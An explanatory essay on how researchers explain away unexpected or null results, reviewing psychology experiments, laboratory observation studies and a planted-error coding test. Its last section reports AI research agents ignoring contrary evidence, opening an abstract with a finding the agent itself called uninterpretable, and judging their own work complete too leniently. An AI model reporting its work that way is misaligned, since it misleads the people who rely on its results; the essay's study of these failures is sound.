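# Discounting unexpected results: how researchers explain away failed experiments, and what prevents it

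## What it means to discount an unexpected result

Researchers discount an unexpected result when they give an experiment less weight than they would have if it had come out as predicted. An unexpected result here is any outcome that contradicts the analyst's prediction, whether or not the analyst wanted the prediction to hold. Researchers who discount a result typically look at it and find a reason to set it aside, such as a fault in the sample, the timing or the measuring instrument, and the reason is often a decent one. Psychologists have run experiments on this habit since the late 1970s, usually calling it confirmation bias, though that term is too imprecise.

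In a hypothetical trial, a team expects small-group tutoring to raise the reading scores of ten-year-olds. It recruits 480 pupils from twelve schools and, within each school, randomly assigns half of them to three tutoring sessions a week for twenty weeks. The rest continue with ordinary lessons. Afterward, the two groups' scores differ by less than one point on a hundred-point test, a gap that chance could easily produce. This is a null result, meaning one with no statistically significant effect. The team then goes back over the records and notices that one school started five weeks late because it could not find a tutor. Someone argues that this school should be excluded from the analysis.

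Perhaps the late school shouldn't count, since it missed five of the twenty weeks of tutoring. But the records would have shown the same late start if the tutored pupils had gained six points, and the team might not have looked for it then. If it wouldn't have, the team is engaged in selective scrutiny, which means checking a study more or less closely depending on its result. The alternative is symmetric checking, which means applying the same checks whatever the result. If the team had written down in advance that a school must deliver at least eighteen weeks of tutoring, it could exclude the late school under a validity criterion, a condition, independent of the outcome of interest, that an experiment must meet to count as properly carried out. The team wrote down no such condition, so the exclusion is post hoc, meaning that the team decided on it after seeing the scores.

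The late start did happen, and most trials of this size have something wrong with them. Suppose ten such trials each had one school that started late, and five showed a gain while five showed none. If the analysts check the records only when the scores disappoint them, they will report five successes without mentioning a fault and dismiss the other five trials as botched, citing a real fault that all ten shared.

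### Four habits under one name

Confirmation bias is a broad term for tendencies to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987) complained in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that investigators had used the term to mean different things. Four of those meanings matter here, and only one describes what the tutoring team is doing.

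The best-known example is a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told people that the triple 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and let them propose other triples to find out what the rule was. Most guessed something like "increasing by 2" and then tried triples such as 6, 8, 10, all of which fitted. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so people could discover their mistake only by trying a triple that their guess ruled out, such as 2, 4, 7. They mostly tested triples that matched their guess. Klayman and Ha called this a positive test strategy and argued that it is not a bias as such. Wason had picked a rule broader than the obvious guess. If the rule had been narrower, such as "consecutive even numbers", only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could have shown that "increasing by 2" was wrong. How well the strategy works depends on how the guess and the truth overlap,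 which the tester usually doesn't know. In the school setting, the equivalent would be watching tutored pupils for signs of progress and never looking at the untutored ones, which the team's control group already guards against.

A one-sided search for evidence is a different failing. Someone who reads only what tutoring enthusiasts have written will end up with a lopsided set of facts, even if they weigh each one fairly. MacCoun's (1998) review, *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, concluded that people do avoid unwelcome information, particularly after freely committing to a decision they cannot reverse.

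People also read ambiguous evidence as favouring their own view. MacCoun cites a study in which John McHoskey gave the same material about the Kennedy assassination to believers in a conspiracy and to their opponents, and each side judged that it supported them. In another, by Scott Plous, supporters of nuclear power felt safer after hearing about a breakdown at a nuclear plant that stopped short of catastrophe, while opponents felt less safe. If the teachers in the tutoring trial report that tutored pupils "ask more questions in class", someone optimistic about tutoring will take this as a sign of curiosity, and someone pessimistic about it will take it as a sign of confusion.

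Disconfirmation bias is the tendency to search harder for faults in evidence that contradicts one's belief than in evidence that supports it. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, which tested for this bias separately from one-sided search. Participants sought out their own side's arguments when they could choose what to read. When they had to read both sides, they argued against the opposing arguments and accepted the ones they agreed with. So a person can read everything they are given, and look conscientious to others, but still be biased in this way. The tutoring team had a control group, collected all the scores and went through the records line by line. Its bias lies in the extra care it took over an unexpected result, so telling it to be more thorough, or to read the other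 side, would not help much.

### The death-penalty study

Most of this research builds on an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020) reconstructed the procedure to repeat it. Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student read about two fictitious studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared states with and without the death penalty, while the other compared murder rates within states before and after they adopted it. The experimenters swapped the designs so that the comparison between states favoured deterrence for half the students and counted against it for the other half. Neither result could therefore look better simply because it came with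 the stronger method.

After reading the details of each study, along with criticisms and the experimenters' replies, the students rated how well the researchers had done it on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study on their side 1.5 and the contrary one −1.6. Opponents rated both studies negatively, giving −0.3 to the one on their side and −2.1 to the contrary one. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. The students' written comments are more revealing. One supporter, who had read a comparison between states that favoured deterrence, praised it because, as MacCoun quotes, "the researchers studied a carefully selected group of states". Another supporter, who had read a study with the same design but the opposite result, wrote that "there were too many flaws in the picking of the states".

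The study is better known for claiming that reading mixed evidence drove the two camps further apart, which has not held up well. Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on the students' own reports of how far their views had moved, and had no comparison group that read something else. Guess and Coppock gave the original materials to 118 people online and got very similar quality ratings, with a gap of 3.2 points between the two studies among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. But when they also randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that genuine polarization after mixed evidence happens infrequently.

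For the tutoring team, the ratings are what matter. Someone can give a study a lower rating because of its methods and still shift a little towards its conclusion. Discounting a result means giving it less weight, but not necessarily none, and it doesn't require the researcher to believe the opposite more strongly.

### A model of the search for faults

Lord, Ross and Lepper showed that people rate contrary evidence lower, without showing what goes on in between. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed a mechanism in four steps:

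1. A person meets an argument, and material related to it comes to mind automatically, including what the person already believes about the issue.
2. If the argument clashes with that belief, the person deliberately searches memory for something to undermine it. If it fits, no such search takes place.
3. The search turns up stored beliefs and arguments that tell against the premises of the argument or against its conclusion.
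4. The person combines this haul with other considerations, which may be perfectly fair, and judges how strong the argument is.

In the model, the bias enters at the second step, because people search for objections to only one of the two arguments. They can judge what they retrieve fairly and still end up with many objections to that argument and none to the other.

Other accounts could also explain why people rate contrary arguments as weak. Perhaps everyone searches memory in the same way, but each side has stored different facts, so a supporter of the death penalty mostly finds supporting material. Or perhaps, as Edwards and Smith understood a proposal by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, people always use their favoured conclusion as the cue for searching memory, whichever argument they are given. On both accounts, people search about the same amount whether or not they agree with the argument.

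| Account | Time spent on a contrary argument | Number of thoughts about it | Kind of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconfirmation model | longer than on a congenial one | more | mostly refutations |
| Different stored beliefs | no clear prediction | the same | mostly refutations |
| Search from the favoured conclusion | the same | the same | mostly refutations |

The three accounts differ in how much time they predict people will spend on an argument and how many thoughts they will have about it. All three imply that people will mostly think of things that suit them, so the share of refutations can't distinguish the accounts. That share is still needed to show that people are trying to refute contrary arguments, because having more thoughts about them could just mean that people are puzzled.

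In their first experiment, Edwards and Smith wrote a one-premise argument for each side of seven issues, including the death penalty, hitting children and parental consent for abortion. Fifty-four Michigan undergraduates, who had given their opinions on the issues four to six weeks earlier, rated the strength of the fourteen arguments on a seven-point scale. Edwards and Smith stressed that the students should judge whether the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they agreed with it. On five issues, the students rated arguments against their own view as significantly weaker, at roughly half the strength of arguments for it. They spent longer reading the opposing arguments on all seven issues, and the difference was significant on the same five. When asked to write down their thoughts for three minutes, they wrote more about conclusions they disagreed with on those five issues,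 though the difference was statistically significant on only three. On all five, they wrote clearly more refutations when they disagreed with the conclusion.

Edwards and Smith's second experiment used a single argument, against the death penalty, and 85 Brown University students who knew about the same amount about the subject. Students who disagreed with the argument listed 5.21 thoughts on average, about four of them refutations. Those who agreed listed 3.45, about one of them a refutation. Because the students were about equally knowledgeable, a difference in knowledge is a less likely explanation for the gap. Edwards and Smith also compared students who felt strongly about the issue with others whose opinions were just as extreme but less emotional. When the argument contradicted their view, the students with strong feelings wrote more refutations and more often repeated an objection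 in different words, although the instructions had asked for distinct thoughts. A research team listing objections to its own null result might therefore check whether some of them are the same objection reworded.

In the first experiment, the predicted effects did not appear for two issues, executing murderers under sixteen and randomly checking drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggested that students knew and cared less about these topics. This is a post hoc explanation for an unexpected result, and their paper is about people who look for such explanations. It could well be right, but their pretest gives it only limited support. Self-rated knowledge averaged 2.48 out of 4 on both of the failed issues and 2.50 on adoption by gay couples, where the effect was strong. Emotional conviction on blood alcohol checks was 2.92, the same as for the death penalty, where the effect was also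 strong. The pretest ratings single out the two failed issues only if an issue has to be low on both knowledge and conviction.

Another weakness is that people may read contrary arguments slowly because they have met them less often. Edwards and Smith did not measure familiarity, and their second experiment cannot rule this out because it used paper booklets and recorded no reading times. Still, unfamiliarity alone would not obviously make people write more refutations, so the thought lists are better evidence for the model than the reading times.

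Such experiments may not tell us much about working scientists. The lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* warns that studies of confirmation bias are often artificial and often give poor reasons for counting the observed reasoning as an error. Undergraduates judging one-sentence arguments about abortion are also doing a different task from a research team analysing its own data. The effect is moderate in size, too. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) pooled experiments on political topics and found an average correlation of .245 between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it. Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that such experiments pick up rational updating from prior belief rather than bias, and Ditto, Chen and colleagues (2019) replied to them.

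### Expecting a result and wanting it

The team in the tutoring trial had predicted a gain and hoped for one, so the null result both surprised and disappointed them. These two reactions are easy to confuse.

Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, which lead people to use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate, from directional goals, which lead them to use those most likely to produce the conclusion they want. Motivated reasoning, in this sense, is steered by the conclusion people want rather than the one they expect. According to MacCoun, Kunda held that people cannot believe whatever they please; they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. A real problem with a study, such as a school that started late, is far more useful for building that case than an excuse.

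*Motivated Skepticism* (1992), by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, is the standard demonstration that people discount results they don't want. Students used a rigged test to check their own saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency that supposedly raised the risk of pancreatic disease. Those who got bad news waited about thirty seconds longer before accepting that the test had finished, rated it as less accurate and thought of more alternative explanations for its result. They were also more than twice as likely to test themselves again. In another experiment in the paper, students judged someone's intelligence from information on cards and could stop whenever they had seen enough. According to Decision Science News, those who liked the person kept turning cards over, looking for something good to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

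People in these experiments require less evidence to accept a welcome conclusion than an unwelcome one. This can bias the outcome even if they read every card correctly. The tutoring team would likewise have stopped looking for more evidence if it had found a six-point gain.

Even here, expectation is a factor. Healthy students expect to be healthy, so a bad test result was surprising as well as unpleasant. MacCoun argues for a defensive motive because the students with bad results also judged the disease to be less serious and more common than the others did. Surprise doesn't easily explain why they thought it less serious. Their belief that it was more common is weaker evidence, since a person who apparently has a condition has some reason to think it isn't rare. A study by Kunda, which Edwards and Smith describe, comes closer to separating motive from expectation. Men and women read an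 argument linking caffeine to a disease that, they learned, affects only women, and the women found the argument weaker than the men did. Presumably neither sex had much prior opinion about the link, and only the women had reason to hope it was false.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, explains with a little probability theory why the two are so hard to separate in data. A reasoner who updates correctly multiplies the prior odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

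posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the tutoring team starts at 4 to 1 in favour of tutoring, and a null result from a trial this size is three times as likely if tutoring does nothing as it is if tutoring works. The likelihood ratio for "tutoring works" is then one third, and the odds should fall to 4 to 3. A team that talks itself into treating the trial as nearly uninformative, with a ratio of five sixths, ends at 10 to 3 and has hardly moved. In Kahan's terms this is confirmation bias if the team's prior belief set the lower weight, and motivated reasoning if some goal other than accuracy set it. An observer sees the same thing in both cases, a strong belief alongside a dismissive reading of the evidence. Worse, the wish may have produced the belief in the first place, in which case belief and dismissal go together though neither causes the other. (Whether a strong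 prior ever entitles the team to doubt the trial more is a separate dispute.)

Separating the effect of expecting a result from the effect of wanting it requires people whose hopes and expectations differ. A school-district treasurer, for example, might expect tutoring to work but hope it doesn't, because the district would then have to pay for tutors. A null result would contradict the treasurer's prediction but be good news. If the treasurer looks for the late school as eagerly as the team does, expectation alone is enough to prompt the search. If only the team looks, wanting matters. Few researchers are in the treasurer's position, since people mostly study treatments they believe in, and the participants in the death-penalty study presumably both believed in their side and wanted it to win. Edwards and Smith's comparison of hot and cool opinions of equal extremity suggests that something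 besides belief plays a part. However, how far students agree with a statement is only a rough guide to how sure they are, and Edwards and Smith's model deliberately leaves out motivation. MacCoun, citing Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi, thinks that arguments over "hot" and "cold" causes rarely produce a clear winner. Celniker and Ditto have since designed experiments to separate expectation from desire.

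Researchers have reason to be wary even if they don't know whether expectation alone can lead an analyst to discount a result. If it can, an analyst with a firm prediction but no stake in tutoring is also at risk, and a declaration of no competing interests would not reveal that risk.

### The forms discounting takes

Once the tutoring team wants a reason to set its null result aside, it has several routes:

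- It can exclude the run. The late school goes, and the team analyses the other eleven.
- It can blame the method: the reading test was too coarse, the tutors too inexperienced, twenty weeks too short.
- It can repeat the trial until it "works", and then refer to the earlier attempts as pilots.
- It can redefine the outcome. Reading scores did not move but attendance did, so the trial becomes a trial of attendance.
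- It can confine the finding to a subgroup, saying that tutoring fails only with pupils who were already reading well.

Taber and Lodge recognise several of these in their own profession, where researchers whose studies have "failed" pick apart the design and recode the variables. Repetition looks the most innocent because replication is good scientific practice, but it does harm when researchers stop as soon as they get the result they wanted. Over five independent trials at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a treatment that does nothing has about a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one statistically significant difference in either direction. Ditto and Lopez's students followed the same stopping rule when they retested themselves mainly after bad news.

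Medicine has its own terms for some of this. Kaptchuk (2003), in *Effect of interpretive bias on research evidence*, calls it rescue bias when researchers discount data by finding selective faults in the experiment. In a variant, auxiliary hypothesis bias, they accept the experiment but claim that the result would have been different under other conditions, such as a different dose, time or group of patients. Kaptchuk describes rescue bias as a deliberate attempt to evade the evidence, which seems too strong as a general account. In Edwards and Smith's model, people search for objections deliberately but may sincerely think they are evaluating the argument. If Kunda is right about the dispassionate observer, researchers often persuade themselves before they persuade anyone else.

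Kaptchuk's main example of rescue bias is a 1977 US Veterans Administration trial, which compared 286 patients who had coronary bypass surgery with 310 who had medical treatment and found no significant difference in deaths. In the many letters that followed, supporters and detractors of the operation each found flaws that they said had biased the evidence against their side, and the flaws a writer found tended to depend on whether the writer was a surgeon or a cardiologist. Yet limiting a finding to some of the patients was medically sound in this case, because surgery clearly did benefit one subgroup, the 113 patients with an obstruction of the left main coronary artery.

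Advocates of hormone replacement therapy made a similar argument. When early randomised trials showed that the treatment did not reduce the risk of coronary heart disease, the advocates replied that the women in those trials already had heart disease too advanced for hormones to help, and that the therapy might still protect healthy women. Looking back, Kaptchuk treats the caution over those early trials as a misreading encouraged by a plausible story about oestrogen and the heart. The surgeons in the bypass case could point to patients inside the trial who had done better, whereas the advocates of hormone therapy appealed to women whom the trials had not included.

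## How often researchers and analysts do it

Nobody knows how often researchers discount unexpected results, because they mostly do it before anyone outside the team sees the data, and published papers seldom list the results their writers blamed on a bad batch of cells or a bug in a program. In a few studies, investigators watched people as results came in, or planted a mistake to see who would find it. These studies give quite different impressions of how much the direction of a result matters.

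### First reactions in three laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar followed three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, interviewing the scientists, reading their drafts and recording their weekly meetings. The scientists were studying how genes control replication in bacteria, parasites and viruses, including HIV. In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed twelve of the meetings, four from each laboratory, and recorded whether each result matched the scientists' prediction and how the scientists explained it.

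The meetings covered 165 experiments with 417 results, and 223 of the results, just over half, contradicted a prediction. When a result matched the prediction, the scientists typically went on to their next planned experiment. When it didn't, they looked for a cause, and in 196 of the 223 cases they blamed the method, for instance a wrong incubation temperature. In the other 27, they looked for a theoretical explanation in an existing or revised model.

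They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, sometimes by repeating the same procedure and sometimes with a modified procedure or similar control conditions in another experiment. In 84 cases the unexpected result came back, and by then the scientists had mostly changed their minds about where to look:

| | Blamed the method | Gave a theoretical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance (223 results) | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
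| After it recurred (84 results) | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

The first row seems to show selective scrutiny in scientists' daily work, since they checked the procedure when a result surprised them and otherwise moved on. The study doesn't measure selective scrutiny, however, because it doesn't report how many expected results anyone questioned, and nobody independently checked whether the explanations in the 196 cases, such as an incubator at the wrong temperature, were right. Some must have been. In interviews after the meetings, the scientists said they suspected the method first because experiments in their field so often fail for mundane reasons.

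The second row is the encouraging one, because these scientists did not throw unexpected results away, and most of them stopped blaming the equipment when a result persisted. Fugelsang and colleagues take this as evidence that repetition overcomes the initial bias, and to a large extent it seems to. But some results may still have been lost. The scientists did not follow up 69 of the 223 unexpected results, and another 70 did not recur when they did. If a follow-up used the same procedure, a failure to recur suggests that the first result was a fluke or a mistake. The failure is much harder to interpret if the scientists had changed the procedure, since the new version might be the faulty one. A laboratory that repeats its unexpected results but builds on its expected ones without repeating them will also catch many more errors in the unexpected results, however honestly it handles each repetition.

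The 61% counts results for which scientists offered a theoretical explanation in a meeting, which is much less than giving up a theory. The rise from 12% to 61% also compares all unexpected results with the 84 that held up when re-examined, and those were presumably sounder to begin with. Part of the rise may therefore come from removing mistakes, and only part from scientists becoming more willing to believe the same result.

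Baker's earlier thesis, *How Scientists Reason* (1994), which Dunbar supervised, analysed four meetings of an immunology laboratory. The scientists reasoned more about unexpected findings than about expected ones, and proposed more new hypotheses about the unexpected ones. The extra attention to surprises therefore goes partly into finding excuses and partly into forming new ideas, so it is hard to call the attention itself a bias. Neither set of recordings supports the claim, common in the older experimental literature, that people simply ignore inconsistent data.

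Baker also describes an experiment by Michael Gorman that may help explain why scientists, whose experiments can always contain errors, first blame the method when a result is unexpected. Gorman gave people a rule-guessing task and warned some of them that the feedback might contain errors, although it never did. Among people told to try to disprove their guesses, those who had heard the warning found the correct rule less often. They attributed contrary feedback to error and used up time double-checking it.

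Fugelsang and colleagues tried to reproduce the pattern under controlled conditions. They paid 32 people to judge whether a red pill made patients happy. The participants first read a plausible account of how the pill might work (it raised serotonin levels), an implausible one (it stopped a bacterium from reproducing) or no account. They then saw 40 patients, one at a time, and rated the pill after every ten. The data were either strong, with happiness 70 percentage points more common with the red pill than with a blue one, or weak, with a difference of 30 points.

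Strong data moved people less when the account was implausible. The difference was statistically significant after ten, twenty and thirty patients but not after forty. This fits the idea that people are persuaded as evidence builds up, but with only 32 participants, a real difference could easily be non-significant. People who expected the pill to work accepted disappointing data quickly, while people who expected no effect were slow to accept that it worked. Unlike the first group, the tutoring team was slow to accept its null result. One obvious difference is that the participants had not spent a year developing the pill.

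### A planted error in a job test

The recordings cannot show whether a scientist who found a fault behind an unexpected result would have missed the same fault behind an expected one. Testing that requires giving many analysts the same mistake and varying only the answer it produces. Ferman and Finamor (2025) did this in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, using a data-analysis test that applicants for research jobs at the World Bank took in 2024 and 2025.

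The test worked as follows:

1. Applicants read the results of six published trials of programs that match teaching to each pupil's level. All six had raised scores, by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread).
2. They read about a similar, invented trial and guessed its effect. More than 87% guessed something within the range of the six real ones.
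3. They received data from the invented trial, covering two states. In the column of test scores, the number 99 meant that a pupil's score was missing. A file describing the data explained this.
4. They estimated the effect of the program in one state and then, on a new page, in the other.

An applicant who forgot to remove the 99s would treat every missing score as a real score of 99. Ferman and Finamor arranged the data so that this mistake gave an effect of about +0.15 in one state, in line with the six trials, and about −0.16 in the other, which would suggest that the program had done serious harm. With the 99s removed, the effect was close to zero in both. They randomized which state came first. Applicants could correct everything before submitting, so that the random order didn't affect who got a job, but the experiment used their first answers.

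The main analysis covered 788 people who had shown on an earlier question that they could run a regression, the standard method for estimating such effects. At the first estimate, 7.8% of those whose mistake produced the expected positive result noticed the 99s, compared with 8.8% of those whose mistake produced the unexpected negative result. This was the comparison Ferman and Finamor had registered before the experiment, and on its own it is far from significant. The difference is 1.03 percentage points with a standard error of 1.99, so the data fit anything from about 3 points fewer detections to about 5 points more after an unexpected result.

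Their stronger evidence comes from an analysis they acknowledge thinking of afterwards. It counts people who missed the problem at the first estimate but found it at the second. Only 0.5% of the group that saw the negative result first did this, presumably prompted by the clash between the two answers. The share was 1.46 percentage points higher in the group that saw the negative result second, and Ferman and Finamor attribute the difference to surprise at the negative number. They then combined the two comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise one.

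| Comparison | Increase in detection (percentage points) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate only, registered in advance | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| Second estimate only, devised afterwards | 1.46 | 0.06 |
| Both combined, devised afterwards | 1.41 | 0.051 |

The published figures imply that nearly nine-tenths of the combined estimate comes from the unplanned comparison. That comparison is reasonable, and it is mildly reassuring that its result is close to the planned one's, but it assumes that two conflicting answers are equally surprising in either order. If a good result followed by a bad one is more surprising than the reverse, some of the 1.46 points would reflect the order. The combined effect was also smaller and not significant when the analysis included applicants who had failed the earlier question (0.97 points), and it was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

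Ferman and Finamor report an increase of almost 20% in the chance of detecting an error. That increase is relative to a rate of 7.8%, so it amounts to about 14 extra detections per thousand applicants. Their registered plan specified a one-sided test. On that test, the combined estimate is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.028), but the registered comparison still is not (p = 0.30). Overall, the experiment provides suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a small effect.

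The low detection rate in both groups matters at least as much as the difference between them. About nine in ten applicants who could run a regression, and who had just read that six similar programs had helped pupils, still failed to correct a mistaken estimate that this one had harmed them. Most either did not look in the one file that would have revealed the error or looked and failed to make the connection, whereas the usual worry about unexpected results is that people will search the data until they find something. Better programmers found the error more often overall, but the estimated difference in detection between expected and unexpected results was, if anything, larger among them, although that comparison is too imprecise to rely on.

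If the effect is real, expectation alone may be enough to bias checking, since the applicants had no stake in whether an invented teaching program worked. But they did have a stake in looking competent, and an estimate that agreed with six published trials may have felt safe to show an employer. The experiment therefore separates expecting a result from wanting it better than most experiments do, but not fully.

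### Psychologists and other people's replications

The largest study of how researchers respond to contrary evidence found much less sign of this bias. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) followed 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards, while large groups of laboratories were repeating well-known social psychology experiments. Each psychologist read summaries of up to three of the original findings, then estimated how big each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivially small. A year or more later, they read the replication results and made the same estimates again.

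For comparison, McDiarmid calculated what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have concluded from the same starting point. The calculation turned each person's first answers into a bell-shaped curve of possible effect sizes and averaged it with the replication result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. When the replication should have lowered people's confidence, their average confidence fell from 63% to 28%, but a Bayesian reasoner's would have fallen to 5%. When the replication should have raised their confidence, the average rose from 68% to 80%, but a Bayesian reasoner's would have reached 97%.

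The psychologists changed their beliefs substantially, but by less than the evidence warranted. They made about three-fifths of the warranted change when the evidence went against the effect and about two-fifths when it supported it. Disconfirmation bias doesn't easily explain the second figure, because people who resist only contrary evidence should readily become more confident in something they already lean towards believing. McDiarmid's findings look more like a general tendency to respond too little to new evidence.

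The size of the shortfall depends on the benchmark's assumption that psychologists trust the replication completely and regard it as a test of the same effect. Many didn't, perhaps with good reason. But even those who gave the replication the highest quality rating and saw only minor differences from the original ended at 17%, compared with the 4% predicted by the model. McDiarmid also calculated that the gap would disappear only if people's initial beliefs were almost three times as precise as the model assumed.

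The study tested directly for selective fault-finding. In the first round, before any results were available, about half the participants were randomly chosen to read and rate the replication's planned method. They rated it again once they knew the outcome. If psychologists look for faults in replications that threaten their beliefs, those most confident in the original effect should have lowered their ratings most after the replication failed.

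In the main analysis, people with stronger initial beliefs raised their quality ratings slightly less (a standardised coefficient of −0.09, p = 0.036), a faint sign of motivated fault-finding. McDiarmid no longer found this when averaging each person's answers across studies or comparing people who had given similar ratings the first time. Initial belief also had no detectable link with deciding afterwards that the replication had differed from the original in important ways. McDiarmid concluded that there was little evidence of motivated fault-finding, but that the data could not rule out a small effect.

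The results on personal investment are more mixed than the dissertation's summary suggests. Psychologists who most wanted an effect to hold up lowered their confidence more after a failed replication, largely because they had started out more confident. Among people who started at the same level, those with more invested ended up slightly more confident, by about two percentage points for each step on a five-point scale (p = 0.043). The difference is tiny and comes from an unplanned analysis, but its direction is consistent with motivated reasoning, and McDiarmid treats it as a null result in the discussion. Self-described experts on confirmation bias did no better than anyone else.

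### Why the studies disagree

The biologists nearly always blamed the method, the job applicants may have checked a little more when surprised, and the psychologists hardly changed their opinion of a method. Jonathan Koehler found that scientists rate studies more highly when they agree with the conclusions, which makes the pattern even less clear.

The most important difference is probably whose work people were judging. The biologists had done the experiments themselves and knew about the shortcuts and doubtful reagents. A psychologist reading a one-page summary of someone else's replication would know of far fewer possible faults. The replication teams had also published their plans in advance, used large samples and asked the original researchers for comments, so a critic would have found fewer obvious faults even with full access. Even someone determined to explain away a result needs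 a fault to point to, such as the tutoring team's school that started late.

The setting also mattered. A laboratory meeting is a private conversation among colleagues, and an applicant debugging a program has no audience until submitting the final answer. McDiarmid's participants were psychologists answering a questionnaire from other psychologists. McDiarmid acknowledges that many may have guessed it was about changing one's mind, which gave them an easy way to look fair. But those who had rated a method in the first round might have felt bound by their recorded opinion a year later, if they remembered it.

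A third explanation is that the studies measured different stages of the same process. In Edwards and Smith's model, bias enters when people decide to search for objections, before they make a final judgment. The meeting recordings and the coding test concern whether people look for a fault, while McDiarmid asked for an overall verdict on a three-point scale. A psychologist could spend an hour looking for something wrong with an unwelcome replication, find nothing, and give it the same mark as before. The scale would show no bias, and in a sense the conclusion would have none, but the psychologist would not have spent that hour checking a welcome result.

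No study has varied these features one at a time, so choosing among the explanations is partly guesswork. The evidence seems to fit the view that researchers are most likely to discount an unexpected result when it comes from their own data and they have not yet shown it to anyone. Researchers are also hardest to observe at that stage.

### Political views and shared data

A project on immigration comes closer to that situation, because its researchers analysed data themselves and held political views on the subject. In it, 71 teams totalling 158 researchers used the same survey data to test whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programs. The researchers stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. The economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau later compared those views with the teams' 1,253 estimates. Teams that favoured immigration tended to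 report more positive effects on support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to report more negative ones. The teams had chosen different statistical models, and other participants gave lower ratings to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

Breznau and many co-authors had earlier reached a different conclusion from the same project. They reported that the researchers' prior beliefs barely predicted their results, and that more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after they had coded every decision they could identify. Both findings can be true, because political views could shift the average estimate while accounting for very little of the spread around it. The link with ideology is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular team will find.

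The comparison also calls for caution because nobody can randomly assign political views, and people who favour more immigration may differ from others in their discipline or statistical training. Teams opposed to immigration were also rare, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the comparison.

The study is quite indirect evidence about how researchers treat unexpected results. Researchers can want more immigration without predicting that it leaves support for welfare intact. A team could also reach an estimate it liked without discounting one it disliked, if its members had always preferred a certain kind of model. The final estimate would look the same if they had instead tried several models and criticized only those that gave unwelcome results.

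### AI research agents

AI research agents, programs that use a language model to plan a study, run it and write it up, leave a fuller record. Their logs often show when a result came in and what the agent wrote about it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs, in which eight agents each attempted a hundred tasks based on published research, and sorted what went wrong into 45 patterns.

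In one run, the agent tested whether any model could exceed 85% accuracy on data the agent had simulated. None did, and the agent declared the hypothesis refuted. In its discussion, it called it "plausible" that the simulated data were harder than real data would be, then dismissed this possibility with three arguments unrelated to the difficulty of the data. An earlier version of the simulation, with a stronger signal, had produced 100% accuracy.

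Fei and colleagues classify this as confirmation bias, but the agent did almost the opposite of what the tutoring team did. It dismissed a good reason to doubt that its experiment had failed, defending its verdict rather than its prediction. In another run, which is closer to the human pattern, an agent had predicted that different kinds of battery wear would dominate under different conditions. It found that one kind dominated throughout and reinterpreted this as a series of transitions within that kind. In a third, the agent reported that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. It opened the abstract with this finding, even though it noted in its own review section that the network was almost certainly broken and called the finding "uninterpretable".

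The study reports that agents showed confirmation bias in 32.2% of runs, and that in 60.8% they acknowledged contrary evidence and then ignored it in their conclusions. These percentages are less reliable than the examples because they come from an AI judge whose instructions normally required at least 28 problems per run. If a report did not meet the quality rules, the judge had to redo it and list at least five more problems. A later step could still leave a problem unclassified, and the judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each pattern. They also did not compare how agents treated the same fault when the result was welcome and when it was unwelcome, so the percentages do not measure how selective the agents were.

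An earlier and larger study has the same gap. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. They found that agents gathered evidence but failed to use it in 68% of the runs' reasoning records, and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. The 26% is a share of all records, including those with no refutation, so it doesn't mean that agents resisted refutation three times out of four. Agents also neglected evidence most often in routine workflows (82%) and least often in tasks that required them to test hypotheses (60%), which looks more like general inattention than resistance to unwelcome results. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all well behind the current ones.

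Agents can also be inattentive when checking their work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) manually inspected 64 attempts at open research problems and found that agents were too lenient in judging whether they had finished. One agent wrote a program to confirm that it had run every planned experiment, but the program took its list of experiments from the code that had launched them instead of from the original plan, so it would not have flagged an experiment that the agent had forgotten to launch.

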